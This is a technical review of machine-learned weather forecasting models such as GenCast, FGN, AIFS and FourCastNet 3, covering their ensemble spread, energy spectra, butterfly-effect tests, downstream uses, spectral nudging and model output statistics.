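Both kinds of training give sharp ensemble members. *FourCastNet 3* reports realistic spectra for up to 60 days. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, the journal version of the GenCast paper, shows that the spectra of GenCast's members closely match ERA5's after one day and 15 days. Slightly changing the starting state of a single-forecast model such as GraphCast also produces an ensemble, but its members blur.

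### Where the differences between members come from

The main learned ensembles differ in how they add randomness and in what their training scores.

| Model | Training | Random input |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast | Diffusion | A new map of independent noise at each 12-hour step |
| AIFS ENS | CRPS at each grid point | Independent noise at each point of an internal grid |
| FourCastNet 3 | CRPS at each grid point and for each wave pattern | Noise maps correlated in space and time |
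| FGN | CRPS at each grid point | 32 random numbers shared by the whole globe |
| NeuralGCM ensemble | CRPS at each grid point and for wave patterns up to a cutoff | Noise maps with learned correlations in space and time |

FGN has the simplest source of randomness. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) explain in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that the 32 numbers adjust the network's internal calculations in the same way everywhere on the globe, so each new set in effect gives a slightly different network. The developers also trained four networks from different random starting parameters, and each supplies a quarter of the members. The 32 numbers represent uncertainty about the weather, and the differences between the four networks represent uncertainty about the model.

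In the ensemble version of the hybrid NeuralGCM, Kochkov and colleagues add noise to the encoder, which converts ERA5 data into the solver's variables, and to the neural network that handles each column of air. The solver still calculates how air moves between columns, so interactions between large and small motions come mostly from equations, as long as its coarse 1.4-degree grid can represent both.

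### What scoring each point separately leaves out

A model can have the best possible CRPS in every grid cell and still produce impossible weather. Suppose exactly one storm always occurs in one of two cells, with a 50% probability for each cell. If an ensemble model gives each cell a 50% chance of a storm independently of the other, its distribution for each cell is correct, so its CRPS is the lowest possible. But a quarter of the members have storms in both cells, and another quarter have none.

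Scoring the total depth over both cells exposes the error. The true total is always 10, but the independent members have totals of 0, 10 and 20 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Their CRPS for the total is 5 − 3.75 = 1.25, whereas an ensemble that always puts one storm in one of the cells scores 0.

FourCastNet 3's training includes scores of this broader kind, which measure errors in wave patterns. The strength and position of each pattern depend on values all over the globe, so the scores reward getting some of the relations between places right. But they score each pattern separately, and a front or a cyclone exists only where many patterns line up. Diffusion models train on whole maps and can in principle learn all these relations, but they aren't guaranteed to. *ArchesWeatherGen*, which presents another sharp generative model, calls guaranteed physical consistency an open problem.

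FGN's shared random numbers make independent cells less likely, because the network has no separate source of randomness for each cell. But sharing does not ensure that the cells are related correctly. A network could use one random number to put storms in both cells half the time and in neither cell the other half, and each cell would again have a perfect score. Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their design gives no guarantee, but they speculate that, with so little randomness available, the easiest way for the network to score well everywhere is to learn how the cells depend on one another.

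### Evidence that FGN learned the relations anyway

The pooled scores support this explanation. Alet and colleagues averaged the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across and calculated the CRPS of the averages. FGN's scores were 8.7% better than GenCast's on average, and 7.5% better for the highest value in each area. FGN also did better on two quantities that combine predicted variables. Its CRPS was 4.8% lower for wind speed, which depends on both the eastward and northward winds, and 7.8% lower for the thickness of the layer between 500 and 300 hPa.

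Part of this lead must come from FGN's better forecasts at single points, where its CRPS was 6.5% lower on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate how well FGN captures the relations between points. But GenCast was trained on whole maps, and a model that got these relations badly wrong would have been unlikely to beat it on almost every pooled score.

Training on longer rollouts could have helped FGN indirectly, because the weather at each step depends on how values at different points fit together at the previous step. Alet and colleagues checked this with a smaller version using only one network and no rollout training. It still outperformed GenCast on nearly all measures, so scoring points separately was enough in practice.

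The strongest evidence that such training can preserve a physical relation comes from tropical cyclones. A cyclone with lower central pressure normally has stronger winds, but FGN's training never scores wind and pressure together. Chalumeau and colleagues took the strongest 10-metre wind and the lowest sea-level pressure around each cyclone in every ensemble member, at each forecast time with suitable observations. They ranked the winds and pressures separately and correlated the ranks. Ranking removes any steady bias in intensity, which matters because both learned models make cyclones too weak.

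| Storms and source | Rank correlation of wind and pressure |
|---|---|
| 2025: HRES analysis | −0.88 |
| 2025: GenCast, operational | −0.84 |
| 2025: FGN | −0.83 |
| 2021–23: ERA5 | −0.86 |
| 2021–23: IFS ensemble | −0.84 |
| 2021–23: GenCast | −0.83 |
| 2021–23: FourCastNet 3 | −0.83 |

FGN's correlation is almost as strong as the analysis's and practically equal to GenCast's. In the earlier seasons, the learned ensembles also matched the numerical one. Independent errors in wind and pressure would have weakened these correlations, so the results are good evidence that point-by-point training need not produce unrelated fields.

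However, the test is less strict than it looks, because it pools different storms and lead times. Suppose differences between storms and lead times account for 80% of the variance in both wind and pressure, and that this part of the wind is perfectly anticorrelated with this part of the pressure. Even if each member drew the remaining 20% of its wind and pressure independently, the pooled correlation would still be about −0.8. Comparing members within one storm at one lead time would be a harder test. A correct ranking also doesn't show that the wind is right for a given pressure, as Chalumeau and colleagues note.

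FGN's humidity maps sometimes contain honeycomb patterns that follow the network's internal mesh. Alet and colleagues suspect that the model's 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which could force false relations between nearby points. They also found, by looking at spectra, that one of the networks they had trained produced some unstable forecasts, so they trained a replacement.

### Energy at small scales in five ensembles

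Comparing cyclone winds with pressures tests one physical relation in one kind of storm. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026), Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues looked instead at how energy moves between scales. Large-scale air motion behaves roughly like two-dimensional turbulence, in which energy passes on balance from smaller to larger motions. A model could have the right amount of energy at every scale and still get this transfer wrong.

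They compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast, AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM with ECMWF's numerical ensemble. All the forecasts began at midnight UTC on 26 June 2021, during strong thunderstorm activity over North America, and ran for five days. For the wind at 500 hPa, the researchers calculated the kinetic energy at each wavenumber *n* and subtracted the energy at the start:

$$\Delta E(n,\tau)=E(n,\tau)-E(n,0)$$

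Here *τ* is the lead time. A negative value means that motions of that size have lost energy since the forecast began.

| Ensemble | Energy at small scales | Change in small-scale energy after 108 hours |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | Realistic | Falls |
| NeuralGCM | Too low beyond about wavenumber 70 | Falls, but less than in the IFS at the finest scales |
| FourCastNet 3 | Realistic | Stays near zero, with a peak near wavenumber 100 |
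| AIFS ENS | Realistic | Rises |
| GenCast | Realistic | Rises |

All four models closely followed the IFS at wavenumbers below about 50, or wavelengths above 800 km. At smaller scales, the purely learned models had realistic spectra but not the expected loss of energy. NeuralGCM lost energy as expected but had too little energy at wavelengths below about 570 km. That is close to the 500 km wavelength below which its training didn't score wave patterns, and its solver also filters those shorter waves to remain stable.

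Chen and colleagues interpret the falling energy as a sign of transfer to larger scales, but they didn't calculate the transfer. Energy at small scales also falls when friction or numerical damping removes it, so NeuralGCM's filter could produce the same decrease without any realistic transfer. The comparison with the IFS has a similar problem because IFS members start with small disturbances that represent errors in the observations, and some of the lost energy may be these disturbances fading. A learned ensemble that starts from one undisturbed ERA5 state has no such disturbances.

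The study also can't show how the models behave in other seasons or weather patterns, because all fifty ensemble members start on the same date and cover the same five days. It is best read as showing that a forecast can have a realistic spectrum and still change unrealistically over time. Its ranking of NeuralGCM above the other models for energy transfer is much less certain.

### A year of GenCast forecasts

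The build-up of small-scale energy in GenCast is better supported. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast with ECMWF's single forecast and ensemble throughout 2021, using winds at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. GenCast's small-scale spectrum had already flattened at the first forecast step, and the same flattening appeared in other versions of GenCast and in AIFS ENS.

The researchers also split the wind into its rotational and divergent parts. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, an account of the study, explains that at small scales the two parts had equal energy in GenCast, as they would in random noise, but remained distinct in the numerical models. Maps of how sharply wind energy changed from place to place showed narrow filaments along the edges of the jet stream for ERA5 and the numerical forecasts, but a grainy texture all over for GenCast.

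This account attributes the numerical models' loss of small-scale energy to dissipation, whereas Chen and colleagues attribute a similar loss to transfer towards larger scales. Both processes can occur, and a change in the spectrum alone can't distinguish them. The equal rotational and divergent energy is more convincing evidence of a fault because it doesn't depend on how the loss is explained.

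Independent noise at each point is a plausible cause of the buildup of small-scale energy, since GenCast and AIFS ENS both use it and both show the buildup. FourCastNet 3 uses smoother noise and accumulates less energy, but its training also scores small wave patterns directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. FGN has no noise map, yet Chalumeau and colleagues found that its excess of small-scale energy in sea-level pressure grew during the forecast. Repeatedly feeding a network its own output may therefore also contribute.

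### The butterfly effect test

Ensemble members should also move apart at a realistic rate. In current forecasts, the error in the starting state is fairly large, and the variance of the wind between members doubles in about a day. If that rate held for errors of any size, each halving of the initial variance would add another day to the useful forecast, without limit.

Numerical simulations suggest that tiny disturbances in the atmosphere instead grow fastest at first, so each improvement in the starting state extends the forecast by less than the last. If successive halvings of the initial error added a day, half a day, a quarter of a day and so on, the total gain could never exceed two days. Meteorologists call this rapid growth the butterfly effect, and it limits forecasts of even the largest weather patterns to about two weeks. The same name is often used for sensitivity to the starting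 state, which doesn't impose such a limit on its own.

Tiny differences between forecasts first grow in thunderstorms, where they can change which clouds develop within 6 to 12 hours. They then spread through waves and the air flowing out of the storms, and finally grow into differences in whole high- and low-pressure systems. Learned models could miss the early stages even if they represent the last one well.

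Selz and Craig found in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (2023) that Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the fast initial growth of small errors. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), they extended the test to six learned or hybrid models, with the numerical model ICON as the reference. The forecasts again started on 26 June 2021, and each model ran five from initial states that differed by only 0.1% of their usual uncertainty.

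In the finest version of ICON, with 2.5 km grid spacing, the wind variance between forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed only the slow growth typical of large errors. In GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM and the second version of FourCastNet, the variance grew faster at first, but for the wrong reason, because the differences between forecasts were noise spread widely over the map instead of being concentrated where it rained.

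When Selz and Craig ran NeuralGCM and FourCastNet on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, the fast growth disappeared. In GraphCast, the differences shrank by a factor of about five. Rounding errors had apparently disturbed the forecasts more than the disturbances under test. Selz and Craig also checked the location, scale and type of wind involved, because the growth rate alone would have made these models look more realistic than they were.

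A further experiment varied the initial differences between 0.1% and 100% of the usual uncertainty. Results from the coarser ICON versions implied a forecast limit of 12 to 13 days under the chosen threshold. Results from Pangu-Weather and Aurora implied that better starting states could extend forecasts indefinitely.

GenCast was run with its random numbers held fixed, so that only the starting states differed. Normally, it draws fresh random numbers, which create a large spread within the first step. Chen and colleagues studied this normal use, as did Kim and colleagues. Selz and Craig point out that Kim and colleagues therefore examined the growth of ordinary forecast uncertainty, not the butterfly effect in the strict sense. The same applies to Chen and colleagues, whose ensembles mostly had as much small-scale spread at the first step as they could sustain.

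The results are better for ordinary uncertainty. Chen and colleagues found that, at wavelengths of 4,000 km or more, the spread of the learned ensembles agreed with that of the IFS after about 12 hours and then grew at a similar rate. Kim and colleagues found realistic growth at the scale of highs and lows over a full year, although GenCast's spread grew too slowly at the planetary scale.

Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, provide further evidence that learned models can represent the growth of larger errors. For 12 cyclones, they used FuXi to find the change in the starting state that would most alter the forecast around the storm five days later. When they made the same changes in a conventional numerical model, its forecasts also diverged faster than after random changes or changes based on earlier forecasts. The sensitive weather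 patterns FuXi identified therefore also mattered in a model based on equations. This result doesn't contradict Selz and Craig, because FuXi is a single-forecast model and the disturbances were much larger than those in the butterfly test.

### Why better forecasts may lack the butterfly effect

GenCast's forecasts are sharp, with a realistic spectrum over most scales, but the model still doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig suspect that the training data are the cause. Each analysis differs from the true atmosphere by far more than 0.1%, so the data contain no examples of how such a small difference grows.

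Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, propose a related cause, that the data leave out small and fast motions. They tested this in a simple mathematical system with 256 fast variables and 8 slow ones, which stand for large weather patterns. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. When the researchers trained the same kind of network on every variable at every time step, small errors grew rapidly at first, but the forecasts of the slow variables became about seven times worse.

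All these networks minimised squared error, so averaging can't be the main reason for the missing effect in this system. The training data also contained no analysis errors, so missing detail can be a sufficient cause on its own. Analysis errors could still be an additional cause in real weather models.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather. With its 24-hour network, forecasts remained skilful for 9.3 days, and errors of all sizes grew slowly. When they ran only the one-hour network, small errors grew much faster, but forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour network must run 24 times as often, so accumulated errors may explain some of this loss. Errors didn't always grow fastest where it rained, and the researchers don't claim that the network reproduced the real butterfly effect.

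These experiments suggest that learned models may forecast large patterns so well partly because they leave out small motions. The network learns the average influence of small motions on large ones without reproducing the rapid errors that small motions cause. A model that imitates the atmosphere less completely can therefore score better when forecasting next week's pressure pattern.

### Which criticisms still apply to ensembles

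Blurring no longer explains the high scores of the leading learned ensembles. They have better probability scores than the numerical ensemble on most variables, and their members keep realistic energy at most of the spatial scales that matter for highs, lows and the broad structure of storms. The pooled scores and the cyclone results also make it unlikely that the values at different points in their fields are unrelated.

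Sharp forecasts can still cover the wrong range of outcomes. FGN's spread matches its average error well over the whole globe, but Chalumeau and colleagues found that both FGN and GenCast had too little spread around the 2025 cyclones at intermediate lead times. The analysed wind fell outside the ensemble's range too often, and more often above it than below. The global average does not show this overconfidence or the weak peak winds.

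Details a few hundred kilometres across remain doubtful, especially in GenCast and AIFS ENS. Noise at that scale has little effect on a pressure map, but it can affect estimates of rising air. Independent wind errors of 0.5 m/s at two points 56 km apart typically change the calculated divergence by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per second, slightly more than the convergence that lifted air by 6 km a day in the earlier example. Averaging over a larger area or over many members removes much of the noise, so the noise matters more to someone who uses an individual member as a possible state of the atmosphere than to someone who needs the probability of a warm day.

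The missing butterfly effect is not known to harm daily forecasts, because errors in today's starting states are too large for the effect to dominate. Selz and Craig suggest possible exceptions, such as heavy thunderstorms over a continent or tropical cyclones turning into midlatitude storms, when small-scale errors may spread unusually fast. However, the fault is decisive in research on how far ahead the weather could ever be predicted, because Pangu-Weather and ICON can produce forecasts of similar skill but lead to opposite conclusions about that limit.

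## What happens when other models use the output

Many weather forecasts are used as input to another calculation, such as an estimate of tomorrow's wind power or a regional model that adds local detail. A flaw that hardly affects a forecast's main benchmark score can become more or less serious in that calculation. Experiments have directly shown some of the resulting harms, but others are inferred only from arithmetic or physical reasoning, and a later step in the calculation might remove them.

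### Wind power and the force on the sea

The power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed. Suppose the wind at a wind farm is equally likely to be 5 or 15 m/s, and a smooth forecast gives 10 m/s. The forecast matches the average speed, but the cube of 10 is 1,000 and the average of the cubes of 5 and 15 is 1,750. Power calculated from the forecast is therefore 43% below the actual average.

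The size of the error depends on how uncertain the wind is. If the possible speeds are spread symmetrically around a mean *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v^3]=\mu^3+3\mu\sigma^2$$

If the wind speed has a mean of 10 m/s and a standard deviation of 1 m/s instead of 5, the smooth forecast understates the power by only 3%.

A real turbine also has a rated speed, above which its output stays constant. The table compares output, in units of speed cubed, for a turbine still below its rated speed at 15 m/s and one with a rated speed of 12 m/s.

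| | Output at 5 m/s | Output at 15 m/s | Average output | Output for the 10 m/s forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated speed above 15 m/s | 125 | 3,375 | 1,750 | 1,000 |
| Rated speed of 12 m/s | 125 | 1,728 | 927 | 1,000 |

For the second turbine, the same forecast overstates the average output by 8%. The mean of a numerical ensemble would cause the same errors, because they come from averaging and not from the neural network. An operator with a good ensemble can avoid them by calculating the power for each member before averaging.

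The force of the wind on the sea grows roughly with the square of the wind speed. The learned forecasts of Storm Ciarán had peak winds about a quarter weaker than the analysis, so the peak force would be only 54 to 58% as strong. But waves and storm surges build up over a wide area and many hours, so an error in the peak wind needn't cause an equally large error in the height of the water. Measuring the effect requires running a wave or surge model once with the forecast winds and once with the analysis winds.

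### Regional models with learned boundaries

A regional model calculates the weather over a limited area on a fine grid. A global forecast must supply its starting state and then, every few hours, the weather at its edges, known as the boundary conditions. Researchers can therefore run the same regional model with input from a learned global model and from a numerical one, and compare the results.

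In *Impact of AIFS and GFS Initialization on WRF Operational Forecasts*, Arasa Agudo, García-Valdecasas Ojeda and colleagues (2026) fed AIFS output into a regional weather model for three storms that hit Spain in March and April 2025. They used the widely used Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), with a grid spacing of 3 km over Spain. For each of the seven storm days, they ran WRF once with AIFS output and once with output from the Global Forecast System (GFS), the American weather service's numerical model, and checked both sets of forecasts against observations from more than 750 weather stations.

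On its own, AIFS underestimated the strongest gusts by an average of 13 to 25 km/h, depending on the storm, and would have triggered almost no gust warnings. After WRF processed the forecasts, both versions overestimated gusts by 4 to 15 km/h and produced warnings in the worst-affected regions. The AIFS-driven version was more prone to forecasting too much rain, but its rainfall correlated better with the observations.

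The missing warnings are a clear example of harm from using the raw output, although smoothing may not be the only cause. The published list of AIFS variables includes wind speed but no gusts, so some of the bias may come from how the researchers estimated gusts. The forecasts also covered only 24 hours, a range at which smoothing is weaker and the learned model has less of an advantage in predicting large weather patterns. In earlier work on air quality, the group found that AIFS and ECMWF's numerical model gave very similar results.

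Researchers at Nanjing University and the China Meteorological Administration tested another possible source of harm, the small number of vertical levels in learned forecasts. Meteorological Technology International reported in February 2025 that they ran a fine-scale regional ensemble with boundary conditions from Pangu-Weather, FuXi and GFS. Pangu-Weather gave results comparable to those of GFS, and FuXi's were slightly worse. The worst results came from GFS after the researchers reduced its 33 levels to 13, the number in both learned models. This suggests that part of the harm comes from having too few levels. Developers could add levels without making the forecasts any sharper.

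Input from a learned model can also improve a regional forecast while making its uncertainty less realistic. Ge (2026), in *Ensemble Experiments in an AI-NWP Coupled Framework*, ran WRF ensembles for Typhoon Yutu (2018). Compared with GFS input, Pangu-Weather input improved the track forecast by 67% and FuXi input by 50%. WRF also removed about two-thirds of the learned models' underestimate of the typhoon's intensity. But the ensemble members stayed too close together.

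Ge traced this to the boundary conditions, which had too much energy at small scales and too little at larger ones. WRF carried the extra energy to larger scales, where it overwhelmed the random changes meant to make the members differ. FuXi's own forecasts have excess energy at the finest scales, so the excess in its boundary conditions isn't surprising. It is harder to explain for Pangu-Weather, whose forecasts usually have too little small-scale energy. These results come from a single storm, so the percentages may not apply to others.

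### Fields that learned models don't supply

Some models can't use learned output without additional data from a numerical forecast. The blogger waipangsze (2025), in *NWP*, tried to start WRF from a Pangu-Weather forecast, but the forecast had no soil temperature or soil moisture. WRF needs both to calculate how the ground heats and moistens the air, so the blogger took them from the IFS.

Weather services face the same problem on a larger scale. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026), which runs the country's weather service, considers current learned models unable to meet operational needs on their own because they forecast too few variables.

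Developers are filling some of the gaps. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* describes a version that adds soil moisture and temperature, snowfall, cloud cover, solar radiation, wind at 100 metres and runoff (the water that flows off the land). Solar radiation and 100-metre wind are useful to energy companies, and runoff is a first step towards river forecasts.

AIFS produces rain, soil moisture and runoff as separate outputs, and its developers did not require it to conserve water. In a numerical land model, rain must evaporate, soak into the ground or run off. A learned forecast could contain more runoff than the rain and soil moisture can supply. This would matter to a flood forecaster even if each field had a small average error. The AIFS experiments did not measure this possible harm.

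### Negative rainfall

Before the 2025 update, AIFS often forecast negative rainfall. It also forecast more convective rain (the part from showers and thunderstorms) than total rain. Over Europe in 2023, it predicted amounts below 1 mm too often and amounts above 10 mm too rarely.

The usual remedy is to set negative values to zero after the forecast, but this adds water. Suppose that in each six-hour step, half the grid cells in a dry region have −0.2 mm of rain and the other half have +0.2 mm, so the total is correctly zero. Setting the negative values to zero raises the average to 0.1 mm per step, or 0.4 mm a day. Over 10,000 square kilometres, that is 4 million cubic metres of false rain each day. Much of it might evaporate in a river model, but the error always adds water.

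ECMWF instead put the limits inside the network, so that they also applied during training. A final layer turns any negative rainfall into zero. For convective rain, the network produces a number *c*, which the layer restricts to the range from 0 to 1 and multiplies by the total:

$$\text{convective rain}=\min(1,\max(0,c))\times\text{total rain}$$

Convective rain can never exceed the total. For example, if the total is 4 mm and *c* is 1.3, the convective rain is 4 mm. The limit on total rainfall also makes the task easier to learn, because the new network can forecast a dry day correctly by outputting any negative number, instead of exactly zero as an unrestricted network must.

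The update largely removed the excess of light rain and made rainfall forecasts substantially better. In this case, a physical constraint improved accuracy as well as consistency. ECMWF still had to release another version in August 2025 to correct a separate rainfall fault.

### Using a learned model to correct its own starting state

Data assimilation requires more of a model than forecasting does. When an assimilation system uses a temperature reading to correct a short forecast, it must also adjust the forecast wind and pressure nearby, because errors in these quantities are related.

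Suppose a thermometer reading differs from the forecast by *d*. In the simplest case, the corrections to the temperature *T* and the wind *u* are

$$\Delta T=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_o^2}\,d,\qquad \Delta u=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(T,u)}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_o^2}\,d$$

Here *σ<sub>T</sub>*² is the error variance of the forecast temperature, *σ<sub>o</sub>*² is the thermometer's error variance, and the covariance describes how errors in temperature and wind vary together. If *d* is 2°C, both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.5, the system raises the temperature by 1°C and the wind by 0.5 m/s.

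Forecasters often estimate the covariance from the differences between ensemble members. If those differences are mostly noise, the estimate can be close to zero or have the wrong sign, and the reading then leaves the wind estimate uncorrected or makes it worse. To use observations from different times, some assimilation methods also require calculating how a small change in the starting state alters the forecast several hours later.

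The learned models that Selz and Craig tested could still be suitable for data assimilation, even though they didn't reproduce the butterfly effect. The corrections routinely made during assimilation are much larger than the disturbances in that test, and learned models respond more realistically to larger disturbances.

Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested the opposite extreme, with very large and perfect corrections. They ran four learned models for 60 days. After 30 days, when the forecasts had lost all useful skill, the team began replacing the temperature (or, in separate runs, the wind) every six hours with values from the reanalysis each model had trained on. They measured how much the other fields improved compared with an uncorrected run.

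| Model | Improvement in the fields not replaced |
|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52.2% |
| Aurora | 46.2% |
| FourCastNet, second version | 42.6% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% |

All four models had therefore learned some of the relations between temperature, pressure and wind. But GraphCast became unstable when the researchers replaced its temperature at all 37 levels. Errors grew fastest at the top of the atmosphere, and leaving out the 11 levels at 100 hPa and above prevented the instability. One reason for the instability may be that GraphCast's training gave the stratosphere little weight.

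The percentages only compare the networks with one another, not with a numerical model. They are also an upper limit on what the models could do in practice, because real observations contain errors and cover only part of the atmosphere, and a real assimilation system adjusts a forecast instead of overwriting a complete field. The experiment shows that corrections can spread from one variable to another in learned models, but it doesn't show that these models could maintain an accurate starting state from real observations.

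The tropical results need the same caution. Correcting temperatures also improved the tropical winds in Aurora and Prithvi WxC, which Diggikar and colleagues take as confirmation of a 1969 conjecture that a record of past temperatures can determine the wind at all latitudes. A numerical study in 2000 found that determining the wind this way in the tropics requires unrealistically accurate temperatures. The new experiment used error-free temperatures, so its results don't conflict with that finding.

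### Spectral nudging

Weather services can also use the learned forecast to guide the large weather patterns in a numerical model, which generates the smaller ones. This method, called spectral nudging, provides the full set of fields that other models need.

In *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, ECMWF first makes a complete ten-day forecast with a version of AIFS. It then runs the IFS with an extra term in the equations for temperature and vorticity:

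$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t}=(\text{usual IFS terms})-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\bigl(X_{\text{IFS}}-X_{\text{AIFS}}\bigr)_{\text{large scales}}$$

*X* is the temperature (with a small correction for humidity) or the vorticity, and *τ* is 12 hours. The term acts only on wavelengths above about 2,000 km. It removes about 1% of the difference between the two forecasts in each 450-second time step. If nothing else affected that difference, it would shrink to 37% of its original size in 12 hours. The pull is therefore weak enough for the IFS equations to keep changing the large patterns.

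ECMWF doesn't nudge divergence, because that disturbed a natural twice-daily wave in atmospheric pressure. The IFS therefore still calculates the converging winds that make air rise. These winds were much too weak in Pangu-Weather. Nudging also stops at the top of the troposphere, since the learned model is less accurate in the stratosphere.

Other groups make similar choices. *ML-Physical Fusion Models Are Accelerating the Paradigm Shift in Operational Typhoon Forecasting* (2025) describes a typhoon model nudged towards FuXi. Its developers do not nudge humidity, because doing so weakens tropical cyclones. They also leave out the lowest part of the atmosphere, where FuXi has too few levels. *Improving Typhoon Predictions by Integrating Data-Driven Machine Learning Models with Physics Models* (2024) nudges WRF towards Pangu-Weather and also leaves both out, but its nudging is much stronger,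 equivalent to a *τ* of about 56 minutes.

### Gains from nudging

In ECMWF's comparison of daily forecasts from June 2024 to February 2026, nudging kept the IFS forecasts skilful for up to 1.5 days longer in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours longer elsewhere. The number of very poor six-day forecasts, those with an anomaly correlation below 0.4 for Z500, fell from six to three over Europe, from 14 to nine over North America and from 12 to five over East Asia. These counts are small, but all three fell. Nudging increased the computation needed for the IFS run by about 13%.

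Track errors for tropical cyclones fell by up to 50 km, while the storms kept the relation between wind and central pressure found in the ordinary IFS. At weather stations, RMSE typically improved by only 3 to 5%. Errors for extreme temperatures fell by up to 9% over flat land. Heavy-rain forecasts in hills and mountains improved by up to 5% in summer but became slightly worse in winter, though the winter change wasn't statistically significant.

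The hybrid isn't the best choice for every user. AIFS Single kept an advantage of about a day over it in the tropics and predicted near-surface temperature and rainfall better. The hybrid predicted surface winds better for the first five days, which matters more for estimating wave heights or wind power.

A hybrid can also predict a storm that neither of its component models predicts alone. In Canada's first nudging experiments, neither the numerical model nor GraphCast predicted Storm Eunice five and a half days ahead, but the numerical model predicted it when nudged toward GraphCast's large-scale patterns. GraphCast had probably predicted favourable large-scale conditions but smoothed away the storm itself. Correcting the two finished forecasts separately could not have produced this result.

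### Inherited smoothing near the cutoff

If the learned forecast is too smooth at the scales used for nudging, it weakens the hybrid's motions at those scales too. In the Canadian experiments, the amplitude of motions between 2,000 and 4,000 km fell by about 10% towards day ten, a loss of 19% of their energy. The hybrids in WP-MIP had a similar deficit. Blending two different forecasts may add to the loss.

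ECMWF reduced this problem by training its guiding model on 36-hour rollouts instead of the usual 72-hour ones, which had weakened even motions larger than 2,000 km. A learned ensemble provides sharper guidance, so it should allow nudging at smaller scales. But when Polichtchouk and colleagues lowered the cutoff from about 2,000 to 950 km in a coarser version of their hybrid ensemble, upper-air forecasts typically improved by only another 1 to 2%. Lowering it to 470 km brought no further benefit. The learned ensemble's grid spacing was about 120 km, and a finer grid might give a different result.

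The Meteorological Service of Canada (MSC) put its nudged global model into operation on 26 May 2026 (MSC, 2026). It expected nudging to extend useful forecasts by about half a day at day seven. But *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* (Separovic, Husain and colleagues, 2026) reports negligible gains in the first three days and only small gains near the ground. Short-range errors are mostly in smaller weather features, which the learned forecast is too smooth to guide.

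They therefore retrained the guiding model with the loss function that Subich and colleagues had adjusted to prevent smoothing. They then nudged the numerical model at wavelengths down to about 1,000 km, including its humidity and some of its lower levels. RMSE fell by 5 to 15% compared with the unguided model on days two to five. The new hybrid was better than the smoother-guided one at short range, but up to 10% worse after day three in winter and after day six in summer. Because the researchers changed the loss function, the cutoff and the nudged variables together, it's unclear which change made the later forecasts worse. The Canadian service is exploring the sharper version for its short-range system, which supplies boundary conditions for its regional models, and uses the smoother one for forecasts beyond a few days.

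## Model output statistics: an earlier gain in skill without added physics

Weather services began improving numerical forecasts with statistics about fifty years before learned weather models became competitive. Model output statistics (MOS) are regression equations that turn a numerical model's output into forecasts for particular places. The equations contain no laws of motion but still make useful local forecasts. They also have several of the side effects found in learned models.

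### Perfect prognosis and MOS

The American numerical models of the 1960s predicted broad patterns of pressure and wind on a grid with points 381 km apart. They did not predict the temperature two metres above the ground, so forecasters had to work out the local weather from maps of the predicted patterns. Glahn (2020) recalls two statistical ways of doing this in *Operational NWP Postprocessing*.

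The older one, perfect prognosis, relates local weather to the upper-air pattern observed at the same time. The forecaster applies that relation to a forecast map as if the map were perfect. William Klein of the US Weather Bureau tested an early version in 1948 on five-day rainfall in the Tennessee Valley. The method gave the right rainfall category about two-thirds of the time with observed maps, but only about a quarter of the time with forecast maps, which was worse than the official forecaster.

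MOS relates local observations to what the numerical model had forecast for that time, so the equation also learns the model's usual errors. Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined the method in a 1972 paper, which NOAA's *What is MOS?* quotes. It needs an archive of past forecasts from a model that has hardly changed. Dallavalle (2020), in *Post-Processing Weather Prediction Model Output in the United States National Weather Service*, gives the equation:

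$$\hat Y=a_0+a_1X_1+a_2X_2+\dots+a_kX_k$$

*Ŷ* is the local forecast, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature. The predictors *X* can be model forecasts, recent observations at the station, or facts about the place and season. A computer first picks the predictor that explains the most variance in past observations, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the explained variance. Glahn and Lowry used ten predictors for maximum temperature. The coefficients *a* minimise the mean squared error, which GraphCast's developers also minimised.

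Models at the time did not forecast maximum temperature directly, so there was no raw forecast to compare with MOS. In tests from 1969 to 1971, MOS was about as accurate as perfect prognosis and less accurate than the official forecasts. MOS did better with rain probabilities, and in January 1972 its probabilities replaced the ones that national forecasters had prepared by hand for the contiguous United States. Modern models predict local weather directly, so the gain over raw output can be measured. Wessel and colleagues, for example, obtained a 14% improvement for heat records.

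### A temperature example

Suppose a numerical model's temperature forecasts for a town average 12°C, while the observed temperatures average 10°C. Both have a standard deviation of 5°C, and for the next day their correlation *r* is 0.9. The least-squares equation is then

$$\hat Y=10+0.9\,(X-12)$$

If the model predicts 22°C, MOS predicts 19°C. It subtracts two degrees to correct the model's warm bias and one more to move the forecast towards the town's average, because the model is sometimes wrong.

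Developers fit a separate equation for each lead time. The next table shows what happens as the correlation falls while the averages and standard deviations stay the same.

| Correlation | MOS forecast when the model predicts 22°C | RMSE, raw model | RMSE, bias removed | RMSE, MOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19°C | 3.0°C | 2.2°C | 2.2°C |
| 0.5 | 15°C | 5.4°C | 5.0°C | 4.3°C |
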